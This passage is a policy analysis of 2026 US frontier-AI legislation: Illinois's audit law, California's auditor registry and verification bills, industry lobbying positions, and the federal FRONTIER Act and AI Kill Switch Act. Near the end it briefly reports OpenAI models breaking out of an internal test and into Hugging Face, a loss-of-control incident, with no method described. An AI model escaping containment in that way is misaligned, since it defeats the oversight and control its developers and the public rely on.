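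The new part, which takes effect on 1 January 2028, requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed its safety framework and met its duties to publish transparency reports, summarize internal-use risks and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

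The audit report must describe any material failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The enacted law kept the 2028 start, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

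The auditor checks compliance and does not certify that a model is safe, so a developer could pass by writing a weak framework and following it. SB 315 is therefore still a transparency law, but it addresses a weakness in SB 53, which leaves outsiders to detect broken promises from public documents. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read the company's internal assessments but would still have had to interpret the framework's ambiguous wording.

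### What California requires, and of whom

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, and Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, had amended the bills so that they would work together. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. California's Government Operations Agency must open a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A developer that voluntarily paid for an audit of its compliance with SB 53 would therefore need a registered auditor. Auditors must disclose the limits of what they examined, keep records for ten years and refuse to audit their own work. They may not assign anyone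 who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead.

SB 813 creates another status for auditors who can assess the risks of the models themselves. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating these "independent verification organizations", and it must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers need not hire such an organization or undergo an audit to develop or deploy a system. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed an identified standard, though the audit is not conclusive.

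Illinois thus requires a check on whether developers keep their promises, while California prepares for expert assessments of the models without requiring any.

### Where the companies and associations stood

The table combines testimony and statements in Illinois with the lists of supporters and opponents in California's floor analyses, which CalMatters reproduces on its AB 1405 page and in its *SB 813* (2026). A dash means that no position appears in these records or the press coverage; it does not indicate neutrality.

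| Organization | SB 53 in 2025 | Illinois SB 315 | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sought a way around it | Supported | – | – |
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Google | No public position | – | – | – |
| Meta | Praised it | – | – | – |
| TechNet | Opposed unless amended | Criticized the audits | Opposed | Opposed an early version |
| CCIA | Opposed unless amended | – | Opposed | – |
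| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed unless amended | – | Opposed | Opposed an early version |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | – | – | Opposed an early version |
| Business Software Alliance | Opposed | – | Opposed | Opposed |
| NetChoice | Not registered | Opposed | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Criticized it after signing | – | – | – |

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed in New York, spoke against the Illinois audits, though the firm does not appear under its own name. Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act by June and is on neither of California's lists.

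Cost explains the California positions less well than it first appears to. AB 1405 puts no direct cost on a developer that never buys an audit, yet it had five registered opponents in late August. They were probably worried that mandatory audits would follow. According to the floor analysis, the registry would help the state identify reliable auditors "should such auditing be required by law in the future".

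The history of SB 813 also suggests that TechNet cared about who would write the standards as well as what they would cost. In April 2025 the bill would have protected developers from paying damages for injuries caused by a model that a state-approved body had certified, unless the misconduct was intentional. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it anyway. TechNet argued that the state should build on established bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and that the new certifiers might leave out industry's views. Legislators later dropped the certification scheme and the liability protection, and by 30 August 2026 only the Business Software Alliance (BSA) remained on the list of opponents.

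### The opponents' arguments

NetChoice made the most detailed case against the Illinois audits. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told a House committee on 26 May that the bill required "generally accepted auditing standards" for a field that had none, and that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a fine.

The shortage of auditors is real, but "impossible" is too strong. Much of an auditor's job is to compare what a developer did with what it promised, which does not require an agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. A legal duty can also lead firms to start offering audits. According to a 2025 committee analysis of AB 1405, several firms that audit AI hiring tools exist largely because New York City began to require such audits. But checking hiring software for bias is much easier than judging a frontier developer's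 safeguards. California's criteria for expert verifiers are due the day the Illinois duty begins, and its registry can open up to a year later. The first Illinois auditors may have to work out their methods as they go.

Bos also criticized a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" risk and a vague definition of risk to children. Neither provision was in the version of SB 315 that the Senate had passed five days earlier, so she may have been reading a different bill.

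Bos did not raise the First Amendment, although NetChoice had argued in New York that making a company describe how it handles catastrophic risk was compelled speech. SB 315 requires the same kind of description and also makes the developer publish an audit report. Bos asked the committee to reject the bill or, "at the very least", remove the audits, which would have left a law much like SB 53. NetChoice's objection to disclosure now looks less absolute than it did in 2025, though Bos may have asked for the smaller concession only because she expected to lose.

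The American Innovators Network made a similar concession. In December it had said that New York's law added to a patchwork, but by May it was defending the common framework of disclosure laws against the addition of audits. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, complained that the audits broke a principle of having "three states all following the same framework", as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

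Kudon's argument about cost was weaker. He described the audits as an expensive burden on startups with few or no lawyers, but companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit. His point that $500 million would soon be "not that much money" in AI was better, because an audit would take a larger share of revenue from a company just above the threshold than from OpenAI.

He had some reason to worry about startups that adapt other companies' open models, as he did in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The bill counts the computing used for a model's original training and for later modifications, and it is unclear whether a startup that modifies a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Even if it does, a startup below the revenue threshold would have to provide only a short transparency report and incident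 reports.

TechNet still objected after senators specified who could conduct an audit and what it must cover. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, Schweikert reported.

The BSA's case has hardly changed since 2025. That year it wrote that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources, and the floor analyses of August 2026 list the same three complaints. Although AB 1405 supplies rules for auditors' conduct, the BSA moved from a letter of concern to outright opposition in Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and it stayed opposed after the final amendments. It said it was concerned about any legislation creating audit regimes for private companies' AI. It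 objected more specifically to SB 813, arguing that if courts can consider an audit, a developer without one may look careless, and a voluntary audit may become something every prudent company has to buy. That is a reasonable prediction, although supporters of audits would count that outcome as a benefit.

### The rival liability bills

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival Illinois bills on who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A month later, both companies supported SB 315. OpenAI may have accepted audits in the hope of winning protection from lawsuits in return.

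There is no direct evidence of such a bargain. SB 315 itself gives developers no protection from existing liability, and its provisions do not depend on another bill passing. It creates no new right for private people to sue, but it preserves their existing remedies.

SB 3444, one of the other bills before the Illinois General Assembly, resembles OpenAI's earlier requests. It would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of the bill's requirements by accepting the European Union's code or making an agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to recognize the same two routes. SB 3444 could plausibly be the bill OpenAI backed, but the resemblance does not connect SB 3444 to the company's support for audits.

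A likelier explanation is that OpenAI expected Illinois to require audits in any case, and may have backed SB 315 to avoid additional duties on children's safety. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (House bill HB 4705) also included third-party audits, but it would have added child protection plans for chatbots, much as Utah's HB 286 would have done. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version before switching to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks, according to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. Moore reported that Anthropic supported the stricter bill, but mentioned no such support from OpenAI. Moore did not say whose red lines they were, so OpenAI's motive remains an inference.

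### Why developers backed heavier duties

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 on 13 May, and Pritzker signed it days before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so public pressure after the agent incidents of summer 2026 cannot explain the companies' support there. The incidents may have helped the California bills. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* linked the signing to that week's news about the dangers of AI agents. But OpenAI, which had asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, is not among the registered supporters of either audit bill.

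Competition may have played a part. An audit would require a careful developer to pay a fee and spend some staff time, but it could publicly embarrass a developer that ignores its own framework. That fits Anthropic's argument for SB 53, that legal duties stop rivals from gaining by cutting corners. It fits OpenAI less well, since a company that expected to fail an audit would have had little reason to ask for one, and the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework three months before the company endorsed the audit bill.

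Anthropic's views also seem to have changed. In 2025 it did not ask California to restore the audits to SB 53. In 2026 its requests helped shape the amendments to SB 315, but Schweikert did not report which changes it wanted, and one of the amendments delayed the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 813 said that independent experts should "check the homework" of developers, and that more work was needed to make safeguards and outside evaluation compulsory. This position goes well beyond the disclosure it had endorsed a year earlier, but in the same direction.

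Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's support by telling Moore that the country should have national standards, and that until it did, the laws in Illinois, California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The audits made Illinois's law less like the other two, so a desire for uniform rules cannot fully explain OpenAI's support. The support makes more sense if OpenAI wanted the strictest state's law to become a national model, or at least did not mind that outcome. A single audit could cover the same framework and models that a developer uses in every state, so a national requirement might add little cost.

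SB 315 also gives developers who want one set of rules a reason to accept audits in federal law. Like California, Illinois lets a developer comply with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own. If a federal disclosure law did not require audits, developers would still face the Illinois audits unless Congress displaced the Illinois law altogether.

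## The federal transparency bills of 2026

Opponents of state AI laws had been asking for federal rules since 2024, but until the summer of 2026 they had little to consider except proposals to block state laws. Then Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed limiting state laws on frontier AI in exchange for federal duties on developers. These duties were much like those in the state laws, with audits added. Opponents who objected only to states making the rules had good reason to accept the proposal.

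### What the opponents had asked for

Andreessen Horowitz had already described the federal law it wanted in a roadmap for Congress published in December 2025. The firm asked for penalties for harmful uses of AI and for a national transparency standard. Developers would state basic facts about a model, such as who built it, when they released it, what it is meant for and which languages it supports. SB 53 requires a similar report from frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. But the firm's list left out safety frameworks and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53, so it disagreed with California about the duties as well as about who should impose them.

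The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The phrase limits what a federal law can require of companies but sets no minimum level of protection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection" the same day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI, but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported. CCIA apparently wanted a national standard only if it was light.

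Anthropic drafted its own federal bill, consistent with its earlier view that federal rules would be best but that states need not wait for them. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters. That was a firmer commitment than its 2024 letter against SB 1047, which had appealed to federal policy in general terms, but a weaker one than endorsing a particular bill.

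### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members of each party, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, while states could still have regulated how people use one. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements.

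The draft also included incident reporting and whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. It would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Illinois's audit law requires only the first check.

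Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate" leading state laws to nationwide standards, and that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three laws. Preemption would also have extended beyond catastrophic risk to a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, according to Trahan's office.

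Safety groups attacked the preemption more than the duties. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a founder of the Public First super PAC network, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court to strike down state measures, Broadband Breakfast reported.

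Some industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft would have given groups that had asked for a single federal rule what they wanted for three years. If such a group opposed it, that suggests the group disliked the draft's duties or thought three years too short, although it may have objected to something else in such a long draft.

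### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, built from the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. The table compares SB 53 with the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Provision | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
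| Very large developer | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years |
| Safety framework | Must cover listed topics | Must also meet federal minimum requirements |
| Compliance audit | None | Every year for large developers |
| Outside review of whether safeguards are adequate | None | Report at least every six months on very large developers |
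| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| Maximum general fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |
| Developers subject to that fine | Large ones | All frontier developers |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |

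Both laws define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the federal framework comes from the state laws. Its annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, including the rule that a developer may stop the auditor from taking notes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations and receive the reports.

Basing the tiers on spending as well as revenue partly closed a loophole in the June draft that let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, had criticized this "Ilya loophole", named after Ilya Sutskever. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. But it could spend many billions of dollars and still need no safety framework or audit until its revenue passed $50 million.

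The bill goes well beyond transparency for the very large developers, of which there are about five. A licensed verification organization would judge whether their safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for weighing benefits such as medical research against a small chance of mass death.

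The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. In 2024 Y Combinator had wrongly told founders that SB 1047 could send them to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The FRONTIER Act's prison penalty applies only to people who knowingly defy a specific order.

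If an opponent of SB 53 supported the FRONTIER Act, that would be convincing evidence that they had objected to regulation by states, because the federal duties are mostly heavier. Opposing the FRONTIER Act would be weaker evidence of motive, because a company could accept every duty in SB 53 from Congress and still object to letting a cabinet secretary halt its research.

Opponents feared that light laws would become stricter over time, and they did win one protection against that. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks had both worried about the eventual effect of state rules on startups, and under this bill only Congress could extend the requirements to more startups.

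### What states could no longer do

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the section targets.

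The word "new" makes the clause less clear than the summary. A state could argue that duties it imposed before Congress acted are not new. The sponsors could reply that a ban on enforcing laws makes little sense unless it covers existing laws. The sponsors would probably win, but one extra sentence in the bill would have avoided the argument.

The ban also covers more developers than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, even one below the 10^26-operation threshold for federal regulation. California's trade associations had complained in 2025 that SB 53 missed small but dangerous models. Under Section 9(b), no state could extend its disclosure rules to such a model, and the Under Secretary could not bring it under the federal rules by lowering the threshold.

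The bill would also leave a gap in timing, because large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, but the preemption clause has no delay. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside assessment of AI, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

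Section 9(b) does little else for opponents of state laws. Its three areas do not include a ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one in SB 1047, or a mandatory shutdown capability, which Governor Hochul suggested for New York in September. On its face, the bill would remove the lightest state laws on frontier AI and leave states free to pass stricter ones. A court might find that a particular state safety standard conflicted with the federal system, but a company that wanted one national rule would need a broader clause.

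The bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, rules on how people use AI, protections for minors, and states' control over their own purchases of AI. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive too, since they concern retaliation by employers, not disclosure by developers. State attorneys general could receive the federal incident reports and sue over violations, so states could still help enforce the rules, though they would lose much of their power to write them.

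The sponsors narrowed the subjects that states could not regulate, but unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286, overlooked this on 1 December when he criticized the bill's three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. The three-year limit was in the June draft, and his objection applies more strongly to a permanent restriction.

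### Who supported the bill

The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption won over some of the draft's critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, called the act "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI welcomed the improvements but still wanted changes.

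On 28 July, Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the measure "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called it a step in the right direction. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, praised its "light-touch" approach and single federal standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that uniform rules were better than a "fifty-state patchwork", an argument the trade associations had also made.

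No AI developer, investor or technology trade association is among the nine. CCIA's absence is the most noticeable, because it had campaigned for preemption and the bill would have removed the state laws it had opposed in California and New York. But sponsors use press releases to quote supporters, not to list critics. CCIA may have opposed the bill, still been studying it, or not been asked for a quotation. Its absence is slight evidence against the view that CCIA mainly wanted federal rules, and no evidence of what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google thought.

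CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion does not show that the bill was worth much to the industry. CCIA published the estimate eight months before the FRONTIER Act existed, and assumed that preemption would make businesses adopt AI faster. The laws most likely to slow adoption regulate how businesses use AI, for example in hiring or lending, and Section 9 would leave most of them in place. The frontier laws it would displace apply to a few developers. Removing them could speed adoption only if they had delayed models or made them more expensive, and there is little sign that SB 53 has done either.

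### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would overhaul Section 9. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act bars states from adding to the federal duties in the three areas. The revision would instead use floor preemption, a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force.

A floor would still make the rules somewhat more uniform. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would presumably give way to a federal deadline of 72 hours. But a developer could not be sure that meeting the federal rules was enough, because New York could require reports within 24 hours the following year. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one. SB 53 has a slower deadline than the FRONTIER Act but better protection for whistleblowers, so the answer could depend on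 whether a court compared whole laws or single provisions.

A company that sincerely wants uniform rules and one that wants weak rules therefore both have reason to dislike a floor, so the alternatives they would accept are more informative. A company that mainly wants uniformity should accept strict federal duties, perhaps as strict as any state's, in return for a ceiling. One that wants weak rules would refuse that bargain or keep asking for lighter duties along with the ceiling. The July bill came close to this bargain by combining Illinois's audits and New York's reporting deadline with limits on the states. Supporting that version while opposing the floor would be good evidence that a company wants uniformity. An opponent who rejected both would need to explain which federal duties were unacceptable, and the most convincing objection would be to the emergency powers.

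Few opponents have said enough for this test to be applied. At the December panel, Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". He also worried that states would define AI products differently, which would be especially costly for small businesses. These remarks favor uniformity over preemption as such, but they are consistent with either a light or a strict federal law. Two days before the panel, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether CCIA would accept a floor and what the industry would trade for preemption.

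Leading the Future's position is easier to infer. Its affiliate's ads had asked Congress to replace state rules with a national standard, and a floor would not do that. But the network had not said which duties the national standard should contain.

Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, offered a different route to uniformity, saying that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. If Congress did this well, states would have less reason to add rules. It is a good proposal for companies that mainly object to inconsistent rules, but it doesn't guarantee uniformity because states could still add requirements.

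Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, so Obernolte's reluctance cannot be attributed to the floor alone.

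### How the bargaining changed

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the week Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. The disclosure made it harder to describe the dangers of frontier AI as hypothetical. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but the FRONTIER Act probably would have, because it counts a loss of control as an incident even when nobody is hurt. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

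The attack also prompted a rival bill. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test and at least one was unreleased, so the bill might not have covered the attack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out.

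Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,000 employees of firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote in a public letter that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Emergency orders would give the government a limited version of that option.

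The White House offered an alternative to legislation on 29 September, when Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies will find it harder to argue that outside audits are impossible after publicly agreeing to them. But the accord is unenforceable and leaves state laws unchanged, so a company that wanted to avoid a federal statute could cite it as a reason for Congress not to act.

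Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, which shifted the bargaining further. Before the election, Republican support for federal duties had depended partly on limits to state law. Lieu had said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", but on 9 November he said he would reject a federal ceiling. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, and Trahan published her proposed federal floor the next day.

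Republicans still have considerable leverage. The Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, so AI companies can expect more state laws and have more reason to want a federal limit on them. But the new House majority has less reason to agree to one.

### Where the bills stand

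None of the bills in the table had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again.

| Proposal | Purpose | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal duties and a three-year limit on state laws | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Federal duties and a ceiling in three areas | Sent to two House committees on 23 July |
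| Trahan's revision | Federal duties and a floor | Summary published on 19 November, no bill text |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Shutdown capability and federal shutdown orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 | Combines more than 20 earlier AI proposals | Introduced on 27 April |
| Lieu's second bill | Testing, audits and disclosure with a floor | Lieu is still drafting it |

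LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act between its referral and early September, and Trahan was still rewriting the bill in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the session ended. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write the next bills.
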